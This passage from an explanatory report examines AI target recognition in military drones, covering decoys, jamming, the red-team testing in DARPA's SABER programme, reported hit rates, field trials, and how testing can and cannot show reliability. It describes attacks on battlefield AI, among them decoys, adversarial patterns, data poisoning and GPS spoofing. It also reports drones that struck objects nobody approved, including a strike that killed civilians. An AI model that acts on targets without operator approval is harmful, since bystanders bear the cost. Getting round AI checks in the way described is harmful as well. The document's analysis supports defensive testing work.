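3. In flight, the software keeps every label for which 1 minus the score is no greater than *q*.

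The guarantee is:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − *α*

With 999 pictures and an error rate of 10%, the threshold *q* is the 900th-lowest strangeness value. A new picture's strangeness is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 values, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. If *q* is 0.7, the software keeps every label that scores at least 0.3. Suppose the shape under the net scores 0.55 for gun, 0.40 for harvester and 0.05 for truck. The software keeps both "gun" and "harvester", so a drone that may attack only when "gun" is the only label holds its fire.

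The proof holds even for a poor recogniser, which produces larger sets. It does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 old pictures and the new one is equally likely. In effect, the new picture must be one that could just as well have turned up in the builders' collection. The first snowfall can break this condition, and so can an enemy who chooses what to put under the net. If smoke raises the strangeness of 40% of pictures above *q*, the set contains the correct label only 60% of the time, and nothing in the calculation reveals it.

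The guarantee is also an average over all pictures. If 1% of them show guns, the software could leave "gun" out of the set for every gun, and its sets could still contain the correct label 99% of the time. Builders can calculate a separate threshold for each label if they have enough pictures of each. But the guarantee covers how often the set contains the correct label, not how often a "gun" label is correct, so harvesters labelled "gun" can still outnumber the guns, as in the base-rate example. And if the list has no label for a plywood gun, no set can contain the correct answer for one.

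Some variants adjust the threshold during use as the correct answers come in. An online shop can do this because it soon learns what the customer bought. A drone without a link rarely learns whether the last object was a gun, so these variants have little feedback to adjust the threshold with where they would be most useful.

### Asking a second sensor, or declining to act

A plywood gun has no warm engine, so a thermal camera can expose it. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, with 10 guns and 20 decoys, the drone now also has a heat sensor that accepts 90% of guns and 5% of cold objects. The drone counts a detection only if both sensors agree, and their errors are otherwise independent.

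| | Guns accepted | Decoys accepted | Other false alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 9 | 18 | 48.5 | 12% |
| Camera and heat sensor, cold decoys | 8.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 71% |
| Camera and heat sensor, heated decoys | 8.1 | 16.2 | 2.4 | 30% |

A second sensor that detects heat is very effective against decoys until the enemy puts a heater in each one. Even then, it is worth having because it removes nearly all the ordinary false alarms. Looking again with the same camera helps much less, because the recogniser can mistake the same plywood decoy for a real target in all 25 frames of a second of video.

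Checking sources against each other also limits how far an attacker can falsify a reading. In the simulated drone swarm of Homaei and colleagues, the software compared the signal loss reported by each ground sensor with a prediction based on the positions of the drone and sensor. An attacker could exaggerate the loss by only about 2.5% without triggering the check, or by 5% when the receiver was twice as noisy. The amount of data waiting at a sensor is harder to predict independently, and an attacker could exaggerate it by up to 20%. Designers of other machines can likewise expect the margin for deception to be about as large as the noise in the comparison.

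Extra sensors add weight and use power and computing capacity, as Steckler points out, and the cheap drones most common in Ukraine have little room for any of these demands. The sensors can also fail together, since thick smoke may block an ordinary camera's view and weaken a thermal camera's image.

The remaining defence is to decline to act when the evidence is doubtful. Suppose the designers of the camera-only drone raise the score required for a detection, which cuts the share of guns detected from 90% to 60% and false alarms on ordinary objects from 5% to 0.5%. Without decoys, the share of detections that are correct rises from 15% to 55%, but the drone misses three of the nine guns it would have found. With 20 decoys that still pass as often as real guns, the share rises only from 12% to 26%. Declining works well against clutter but much less well against deliberate imitation, because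 a good decoy scores as high as a real gun.

Holding fire when the target is uncertain also gives the enemy another way to protect a real gun. A crew that can't disguise its gun as a harvester may still be able to make it unrecognisable, so that the drone doesn't attack. Where a wrong attack could kill civilians, this drawback is usually acceptable. With a working link, the drone could send the unclear image to its operator instead.

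### Programmes that test AI against an opponent

The US military's main public effort in this area is DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). Its web page distinguishes natural distribution shift, which researchers have studied extensively, from deliberate attacks on AI, which they have mostly tested in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. DARPA considers these attacks undemonstrated in operational settings and the risks to fielded systems "largely unknown". That judgement seems right for adversarial patterns, but it seems to understate the risk from decoys, which both armies in Ukraine use routinely.

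SABER, a DARPA programme, is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated field exercises. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, describes four months of planning, nine months with ground vehicles, nine months with drones, and a final phase recording the lessons. Bastian argues that earlier work has concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the links between components.

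DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the detailed rules. Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The red team must consider several sensors at once, such as colour and thermal cameras on a drone, and it works with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none. This should show how much Woo and Lee's assumption of full knowledge matters. DARPA measures success partly by the effect on the machine's human supervisor. A supervisor may catch some errors, so the results could understate the danger to a machine that has lost contact.

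One likely test vehicle comes from RACER, another DARPA programme. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that RACER vehicles drove across difficult terrain without GPS or maps prepared in advance. Those trials tested the software against ditches and trees, and SABER adds deliberate attempts to make it fail.

The programme looks for weaknesses and does not develop defences, although DARPA says the red team will share what it finds with the defenders. Kitware (2026) has a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the exercises, and says its work also serves protection. It announced the award in May 2026, so its work should continue into 2028. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Outsiders may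 learn little from the results, because DARPA classifies the programme as Secret and reviews anything that participants want to publish.

Europe is at an earlier stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that civilian methods for testing AI now need trials under adversarial conditions. It proposes establishing such testing in 2026–2027 and an open robustness benchmark in 2027–2029. Governments have yet to turn these recommendations into a programme on SABER's scale.

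### Would a larger model cope better?

SABER concentrates on small models that assign each input a label, the type most drones carry. General-purpose models, which handle text and images on almost any subject, might do better with unfamiliar scenes because their training data are far broader and they don't have to choose from a short list of labels. Such a model could describe the shape under the net as "a long object, partly covered, possibly farm machinery" and take account of the wheat stubble around it. It would probably also have reported a walking cardboard box as unusual.

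Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone*, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first AI model to pass a drone benchmark by the company Andon Labs. Passing shows that the model can do the benchmark's task, but on a battlefield it would also face jamming, smoke and an opponent.

In November 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined whether drones could use general-purpose AI models in war. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that these models cannot yet match human drone operators. The larger models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they have not been shown to do so reliably in varied conditions, and they are too slow for many fast tasks. If a model needs two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 28 metres per second would travel 56 metres before it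 got the answer. Smaller models answer quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions.

Memory and power also limit which models a drone can run on board. A more capable model needs more computing, which means a heavier and more expensive chip that drains the battery faster. A drone can avoid the weight by sending its pictures to a computer elsewhere, but it then depends on a link that the enemy can jam. If it lost that link, it would have to fall back on a smaller onboard model just when the scene became hardest to interpret. GovAI expects armed forces to combine onboard and remote models, with the most capable ones at first running remotely or on a few large, expensive aircraft.

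It forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier AI will need at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if hardware limits and the trend in model efficiency stay as they are. A hypothetical example shows why the range is wide. Suppose a model needs 100 gigabytes of memory and the drone's computer has 8. The memory requirement must halve between three and four times for the model to fit. That would take about 11 months if it halves every three months, and about three years if it halves every ten.

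The forecast covers only what a drone can physically carry. GovAI adds that speed and performance on drone tasks must also improve before such systems are useful in combat. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of human pilots and to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions. It also expects armed forces to field less robust systems sooner, especially for tasks without lethal force or in places without civilians and friendly troops. That order seems reasonable, although a jammed drone with a false position may stray into places where civilians or friendly troops are present.

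The choice of model could create a new weakness. The leading American companies do not release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and GovAI notes that they may refuse to let anyone run the models in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. Developers can instead use open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, but anyone can download and adapt these, including an enemy. Unless the developers change the model substantially, the enemy then starts with much of the full knowledge of it that Woo and Lee gave their attacker.

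Larger models are likely to help most with natural distribution shift, where broad training data is useful, and with crude disguises. It is not yet known whether they resist adversarial patterns better under battlefield conditions, and SABER will not settle this because it focuses on small models. Larger models help much less against a good decoy. If a plywood gun and a real one look the same in an image, a model of any size needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as heat, tracks or the crew's behaviour, and the drone must have a sensor that can detect it.

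## How have AI-guided systems performed under jamming?

In Ukraine, a person normally picks the target for an AI-guided drone, and terminal guidance takes over for the last stretch of the flight, where the link is most likely to fail. The drones therefore rarely have to identify targets themselves. Most of the public evidence on how AI performs under jamming comes from these attacks.

### How terminal guidance works

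One well-documented version is the TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It fits first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the module includes a camera, a laser rangefinder that works over a few tens of metres, and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. An attack has four steps:

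1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen, then selects it.
2. The software memorises the target's image and looks for it in each new frame, even if the target moves.
3. The software steers the drone towards the matching part of the picture.
4. If the link drops, the drone carries on to impact.

The human decides what to attack and whether to start the attack. Once the link is lost, the software alone determines which part of the picture is the target, and nobody can call off the attack. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the TFL-1 guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, while Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 to 1,000 metres. At 80 km/h, the top speed of The Fourth Law's own drone, it would cover 500 metres in about 22 seconds and a kilometre in 45.

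A drone can hit the wrong object even when its operator chose the right one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Oktenli's rule that an approval lapses when the target track changes would have helped only if the software had detected that it was now following something else.

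Terminal guidance also depends on the link lasting long enough for the operator to choose a target. In the earlier example with a 10-watt transmitter, the link failed 1.4 km from the jammer beside the gun. If the software can lock on only within 500 metres, the operator loses the picture 900 metres too early. A Ukrainian manufacturer's chief executive described a worse case in summer 2024, in which Russian jammers along the front line, rather than near the targets, made it hard for crews to keep contact from launch.

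Reports of the lock-on range differ widely. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

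Both could be right, because the range depends heavily on the camera. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree view and takes pictures 1,280 pixels wide. At 500 metres the picture spans 1,000 metres, so a seven-metre vehicle covers about 9 pixels. At 1 km it covers 4 or 5. With a 30-degree lens, the vehicle would cover about 17 pixels at 1 km, but the pilot would see much less of the surroundings.

### The reported hit rates

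CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Its study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

In November 2025 RBC-Ukraine reported that the first ten test launches of the TFL-1 module all hit their targets. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes the same ten launches and adds that army units then asked for 30 more modules. According to DroneXL (2026), The Fourth Law's chief executive said in September 2025 that the module made strikes two to four times as effective and added about 10% to a drone's cost.

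| Who gives the figure | Without the software | With the software | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025, from interviews with officials and makers | 10–20% | 70–80% | Not given |
| The Fourth Law's chief executive, September 2025, in DroneXL | Not given | 2 to 4 times as effective | Not given |
| Early TFL-1 tests, in RBC-Ukraine, November 2025 | No comparison | 100% | 10 launches |
| TFL-1 in combat, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor, undated | No comparison | About 80% | Not given |

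CSIS is independent of the makers, but it collected its figures from people who build, buy or use the drones and did not measure them itself. Ukraine's defence ministry has certified the TFL-1, which makes the module easier to buy but does not establish a hit rate. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the makers of another drone with a TFL-1 claimed a two- to fourfold improvement, the same range the chief executive had given. Defence Matters notes that no third party has verified the headline figures for the TFL-1.

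The figures are also less precise than they look. A module with a 74% hit rate would have about a 5% chance of hitting with all of its first ten launches (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). CSIS summarises its result as a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. It also reports that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Those numbers are roughly what the hit rates imply (1 ÷ 0.12 is about eight), so they may not be a separate measurement.

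The choice of which flights to count could matter even more. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with the software. Fifty lose their link before the pilot can select a target, and 40 of the other 50 hit. The hit rate is 80% if only locked attacks are counted, but 40% if all launches are. If 15 in 100 launches hit before the unit had the software, the first figure suggests about a fivefold improvement and the second less than threefold.

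None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same crews would fly against similar targets and jamming with the module switched on or off at random. In combat, crews choose which drone to send against which target, and keen or skilled units may get new equipment first. Jamming, cameras and tactics also change from month to month, so a comparison with last year's flights cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of those changes.

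Armies have little financial reason to wait for better evidence. If the module adds 10% to the cost of a drone, it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by a tenth, for example from 15% to 16.5%. The purchase would still make sense even if the makers' figures were badly exaggerated. But this calculation depends only on the average hit rate, so it gives buyers no reason to find out what the drones hit when they miss their targets.

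### Keeping the operator in contact by cable

The main alternative to terminal guidance is the fibre-optic drone, which is an old idea. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries video and commands as light, which a radio jammer cannot disrupt. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces used these drones effectively from mid-2024 because they resisted jamming, struck armoured vehicles precisely and were simple enough to produce in large numbers. Both armies turned to them after machine vision proved difficult, and in mid-2025 Ukraine was hurrying to catch up with Russian production.

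With an intact cable, the operator can watch the target until impact and steer away if an ambulance pulls up beside a targeted gun or the gun turns out to be a plywood decoy. The cable also works from launch, so it avoids the gap between losing the radio link and locking on to the target.

The cable's length limits the drone's range, and the spool adds weight that could otherwise go to a battery or warhead. The fibre can also snag or snap, so the drone still needs a lost-link behaviour, like any other drone. Each drone also still needs its own pilot. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard argues that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, which matters to an army short of soldiers. Crews could also launch from further back, out of reach of the Russian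 units that hunt them.

These are good reasons to want autonomy, but they are mostly about saving people and reaching further. An unbroken cable is more predictable than any of the AI systems described here because it lets a person correct mistakes.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones, especially against moving targets. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That was about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. CSIS also found that people still made the decision to attack.

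The first of these judgements now needs revising for terminal guidance. DroneXL reported in July 2026 that dozens of Ukrainian units use the TFL-1, which pilots have flown since March 2025. Nobody has published production numbers, so the share of attacks that rely on it is unknown.

There is also much stronger evidence that some drones choose their final target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the drone was fully autonomous. They think a person programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, and the software then selects a target there, such as a propane tank.

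The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian experts said that its computer was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation, and that the code showed what the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of this one.

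The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but they don't establish that the software chose a target, because a drone could also follow stored terrain images to a fixed point and crash there. The claim that the software chose a target rests on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia chips the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI.

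Tu.no adds that the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and that its wreckage killed the three people. If the investigators are right, the drone killed people despite failing at its task. Because it had no link, jamming could not have stopped it and nobody could have diverted it.

In an earlier report, from May 2025, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare described Russian drones, flying in groups of two to six, that selected targets without an operator's approval. The evidence for the 2026 case also includes recovered software and specific dates and places. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine is running its own tests of target-selecting drones in Crimea. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from them.

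These remain experiments. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that no army had a dependable weapon that could navigate, find, choose and strike by itself. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was still missing. The Zaporizhzhia findings suggest that such weapons do exist, but are consistent with the claim that nobody has made them reliable at scale.

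AI systems also still struggle to recognise targets. CSIS reported in 2025 that AI helps against decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed targets that pilots could see, although its developers had trained it on footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp of the German company Lancelot Systems said its model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, but as the earlier gun-and-harvester example showed, such a score does not measure accuracy. Russia has already tried to exploit the weakness. Stepanenko said that after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russian crews put different paint and tyres on their aircraft so they would no longer match stored images.

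### Anduril's drones in Ukraine and in US tests

Anduril, the company whose software ran the Navy's stalled drone boats, sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, according to DroneXL (2025). The drones struggled with Russian jamming. A November 2025 Reuters report, carried by LexisNexis, quotes a person with direct knowledge who said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans.

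Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming from the start of the war. She said that the company's teams work beside users and send out software updates in real time. She also said that an improved model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and proved the company had learned its lessons. But Chomsky reports that a Ghost X fell out of control during US Army training near Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025.

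Rapid software updates are probably necessary when the enemy keeps changing its jamming. They also make a drone's past performance harder to use, because a crew that learned how last month's version behaved may now be flying with a different one.

The Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry a warhead, had a similar record. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reports that the drones lost communication and missed their targets, and that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both accounts could be true, because a drone can succeed for months and then fail once the enemy adapts. Dates for the hits and losses would help show whether that happened here, but the public accounts give only totals and general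 descriptions.

Two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests at Eglin in Florida in November 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that one dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and Chomsky reports that the other spiralled down. DroneXL calls the tests routine, so the crashes probably show a problem with the aircraft itself rather than how it performs under jamming.

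Some American drones have done better. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI told GovExec (2024) that the company's drone flew within 1,000 metres of jammers in June 2024 without being affected. Sceptical NATO and American officials had told the company that all drones failed those tests, and they also insisted on a battlefield trial. Tseng said the drone passed that too, and a Ukrainian operator confirmed the account to The Wall Street Journal. This is stronger evidence than the maker's word alone, but it is still a success story that doesn't include the number of flights.

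### The 2025 trial in Alaska

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, spent four days near Fairbanks, Alaska, testing whether cheap long-range attack drones could find, track and hit a target with some accuracy while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) is a journalist's first-hand account of the test.

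Two American companies took part. AV brought the Red Dragon, which doesn't depend on satellites to navigate, and Dragoon brought the Sender, which takes off vertically. On the second day, the Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. The Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Neither system did well under jamming, though by the end both had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets.

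Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to explain the failures, because jamming and software bugs can interact in complex ways. Jamming may have caused the crashes, exposed an existing fault, or had little to do with them. The Red Dragon's trouble is still a reason not to assume that a drone can withstand jamming just because it needs no satellites. It can get lost in other ways, and jamming may affect more of its software than the navigation.

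The other two of the project's four contractors were Ukrainian firms that worked with American software companies and tested their drones in Ukraine. One had already met the contract's requirements, while a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory. Albon gives no hit rates for any of the four, so the Ukrainian success can't be compared with the American failures. Emeneker also stressed that the aim was an affordable throwaway drone, not a perfect one. A high failure rate may be acceptable for such a drone, provided the failures happen where they harm nobody.

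### A Swedish drone that chose its own target

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a January 2026 trial at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden. A small drone detected several objects in the snow, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had drawn the area on a map, set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells Amir's report, says that a pilot stood by but did not intervene, and that the link to the drone stayed up throughout.

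Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the software company's own account of the trial at Karlskoga, describes how the drone selected targets. The software gave every detected object a weighted score and updated the ranking as new objects appeared. The drone flew towards the highest-ranked object. If it lost sight of the target, it flew to the last known position, searched there, and resumed the attack once its recognition score passed a threshold. Fog made recognition harder, but the drone continued its pursuit when detection was interrupted.

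Scaleout reports position estimates within one to two metres of the true target, but does not say how many flights, missed vehicles or false detections there were. Scaleout and InternetUA also disagree about the aircraft and targets. Scaleout names an Airolit S1 and launcher, command and radar vehicles, while InternetUA names BAE Systems' ALMA and an engineering vehicle.

The trial showed that a small drone can choose and attack a target without help from a distant computer or an operator. It provided much weaker evidence about performance under jamming, because the link never failed. Scaleout describes the drone as working without GPS, yet lists GPS drift as a source of error in the drone's position estimates. If GPS feeds those estimates, a spoofer could shift both the target's calculated position and the drone's estimate of where it is within the area that people drew.

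The people who set up the trial knew the scoring rules, so the drone was fairly predictable in the ICRC's narrow sense. But they could foresee the outcome only as far as they knew what was in the area. On the test range they knew this because they had placed the vehicles themselves. In a war, a higher-scoring object could come into view during the flight, and the drone would change its target without an operator's approval.

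### Which failures did people foresee?

Armies and manufacturers expected links to fail, so they built terminal guidance and fibre-optic drones. They also know that snow, new paint or too few pixels can stop a system from recognising a target, so they can decide in advance how it should respond, for example by not attacking a target that appears too small in the image.

Combinations of conditions surprised people more often than individual conditions did. Jamming and hills were both known conditions in Ukraine in 2022, but Anduril reportedly misjudged their combined effect on a flight plan. Emeneker suspected a similar interaction between jamming and software in Alaska. A builder who tests each condition separately could miss both interactions.

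The Lancet's turn towards the debris is more troubling than a drone's failure to arrive, because the weapon hit an object the operator had not approved. Both count as misses in a hit rate, although hitting the wrong object is much more dangerous to bystanders than losing lock and falling in an empty field.

Defence Matters found no published data for the TFL-1 on false locks, recognition range or resistance to particular kinds of jamming. Outsiders would also need to know how many drones lost their link before lock-on, which software version each one carried, and what it hit if it missed its target to judge predictability. If all 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 attacked with an 80% hit rate, 2,000 would miss, and the published figures don't show how many of those would hit something else.

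## Can testing show how a system will behave under attack?

A short run of successes, like the TFL-1's ten test launches, is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To see how high the failure rate could still be, statisticians usually find the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, that value is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

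- 300 trials without a failure: failure rate below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%
- 30,000 trials without a failure: failure rate below 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000

A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The approximation is too rough for ten trials, where the exact limit is 26%, as the earlier calculation for the TFL-1 implied.

One failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so testers would then need about 475 trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. At 20 flights a day, 300 flights take 15 days and 30,000 take more than four years.

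The trials must also be independent. If a team makes ten flights a day for 30 days, and each day's weather and jamming largely decide whether the drone fails, the 300 flights provide little more evidence than 30 trials would. The limit is then nearer 10% than 1%.

### Why an enemy breaks the calculation

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. If 30 of the 300 flights crossed snow, the record supports a failure rate below about 10% over snow. Similarly, the Fire Scout's 1,000 flight hours gave limited reassurance because they may have included very few of the moments that could trigger its fault.

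Testers can't try every situation, because weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces can easily combine into billions or trillions of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). But if testers draw situations at random from the same mix that the drone will meet in use, 300 flights without a failure suggest that its average failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%, however many situations are possible.

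Random tests estimate how often a system fails on average, but an enemy can seek out the situations in which it fails. Suppose a drone faces 1,000 equally common situations and always fails in exactly one of them, such as a certain pulse of jamming over a certain kind of ground. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, and 300 random test flights have a 74% chance of missing the fault. The testers' claim that the failure rate is "below 1%" is correct, but an enemy who discovers the fault and can recreate the situation can make the drone fail every time.

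The enemy also has to find the fault, but it can try a different situation against each drone launched. It would need about 500 attempts on average, and an army that sends out thousands of identical drones gives it more than that.

Software updates also weaken the test record, because it applies only to the version that flew. If a manufacturer releases a new version every month, testers making 20 flights a day can complete 600 flights before the next release. That is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%, but at that pace flight testing alone can never show a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

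Some test evidence still applies after a software change. The guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps critical software separate from the rest, so that a change to a map display needs only light retesting. Isolation works less well for a retrained image recogniser, because training can change its behaviour on any image. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

### What the Pentagon's manual requires

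The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines whether the systems work in realistic use, and live fire testing examines how they survive attack and what they do to targets.

Its firmest rule on adversarial inputs is that live fire testing must include data poisoning (corrupting the training or test data) and evasion (deceiving a working AI system). Operational testers must also keep test data that the developers never see, so that developers can't tune the recogniser to pass. This data should contain examples unlike the training data and allow for false or faulty inputs.

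Testers must connect the real system to simulations so that they can safely explore failure states and degraded states. They must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including after it has left the conditions it was designed for. This is close to what predictability means for the crew of a drone that has lost contact.

The manual mentions "cognitive electronic attack", a term usually meaning jamming that adapts to its target, only as an example in brackets, though Oktenli, in his article for the Modern War Institute, reads the manual as directing testers to include it. The manual sets no jamming strength, number of trials or maximum failure rate, so two programmes could both comply after very different tests.

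The manual requires test plans to list the measures that testers must recheck as sensors, data and enemy methods change, and it requires the programme manager to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. But its procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. They exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They would therefore not cover the general-purpose models that may later guide drones.

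### Combining different kinds of evidence

The 2025 guidebook offers non-binding advice on developmental testing, which takes place while builders can still change the design. According to the guidebook, no single method can supply enough evidence, so it recommends combining several in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

For the imaginary drone, the main claim might be "After losing its link, the drone will not attack outside its marked area." It depends on three smaller claims:

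- The drone knows its position to within a stated error. Inertial drift measurements and test flights support this.
- The monitor withdraws permission to attack near the boundary. Simulations and flights support this.
- The software cannot attack without permission. Analysis of the code supports this.

Reviewers then look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. Spoofing is one, because it gives the drone a false position. Until the builders address it, the main claim is unsupported under spoofing, however many flights without interference they have recorded. An assurance case therefore makes a missing test easier to see than a success rate does. Its weakness is that people still have to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

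Simulation can test a system in far more scenarios than live flights can. The guidebook describes simulators that run faster than real time and could cover trillions of scenarios, preferably using the same software as the real machine. Testers should check the results against live trials, comparing the spread as well as the average. For example, a simulator might correctly predict an average miss of 2 metres but never produce the 40-metre miss that occurs once in 50 flights. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing.

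In adversarial testing, a red team looks for weaknesses, repeating the search as it learns more about the system. This is far better than random flights at finding the one situation in 1,000 where the system fails, because the team can concentrate on situations that seem likely to cause trouble. But adversarial testing doesn't produce a failure rate. If the team finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the team may have made the wrong assumptions about the enemy.

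Runtime assurance, the monitor-and-fallback arrangement described earlier, also makes testing safer. If an unproven controller steers a drone toward the edge of the test range, the monitor can take over and bring the drone back, so testers can try more dangerous situations without losing an aircraft each time.

The guidebook uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for instruments that record a system's internal decisions. They store the sensor readings, the software's representation of its surroundings and the options it evaluated. If the drone correctly holds fire on a harvester, the record may show that it identified the harvester, or that it misidentified the harvester as a gun and held fire only because the operator's selection had expired. Without the record, an observer would count both flights as successes. Such recordings can be too large to analyse easily, and they may not explain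 why a neural network gave a particular score.

Analysis on paper can also find faults before a system flies. In a case from the guidebook, a team examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after it had gone through the mandatory safety processes. The team traced how each control action could become unsafe and found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between human and machine. These findings led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

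### Where can anyone test against jamming?

A jammer on a test range also affects aircraft, phones and emergency radios outside the range. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that anyone in the United States planning a test that interferes with GPS or communications signals needs approval under the spectrum rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. Most small companies have no access to a suitable range. Five companies brought drones and radio equipment to a trial in Alaska in June 2025, and most of them had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before.

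The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran that trial, set up a Range Strike Group in summer 2025 to find ways to widen access. Its first tasks included listing the policy hurdles to an electronic warfare test. In June the unit had also announced Project G.I., a prize competition for uncrewed systems that small military teams could use where communications are poor. Selected companies would demonstrate their systems live with military operators. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska tests, told Albon that engineers need to work beside troops and test in the field "all the time".

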